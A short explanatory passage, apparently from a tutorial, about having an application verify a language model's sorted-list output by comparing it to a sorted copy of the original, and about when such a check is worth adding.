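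Instead of relying on the model to check its answer, the application that receives it can keep the original list and test whether `answer == sorted(original)`. This catches lists in numerical order, items converted to integers and missing items, and it takes almost no computation. But whoever writes the check must already know that the user wants dictionary order, and in that case the application could sort the list without a language model. The check is more useful when sorting is one step in a larger job that does need a language model.
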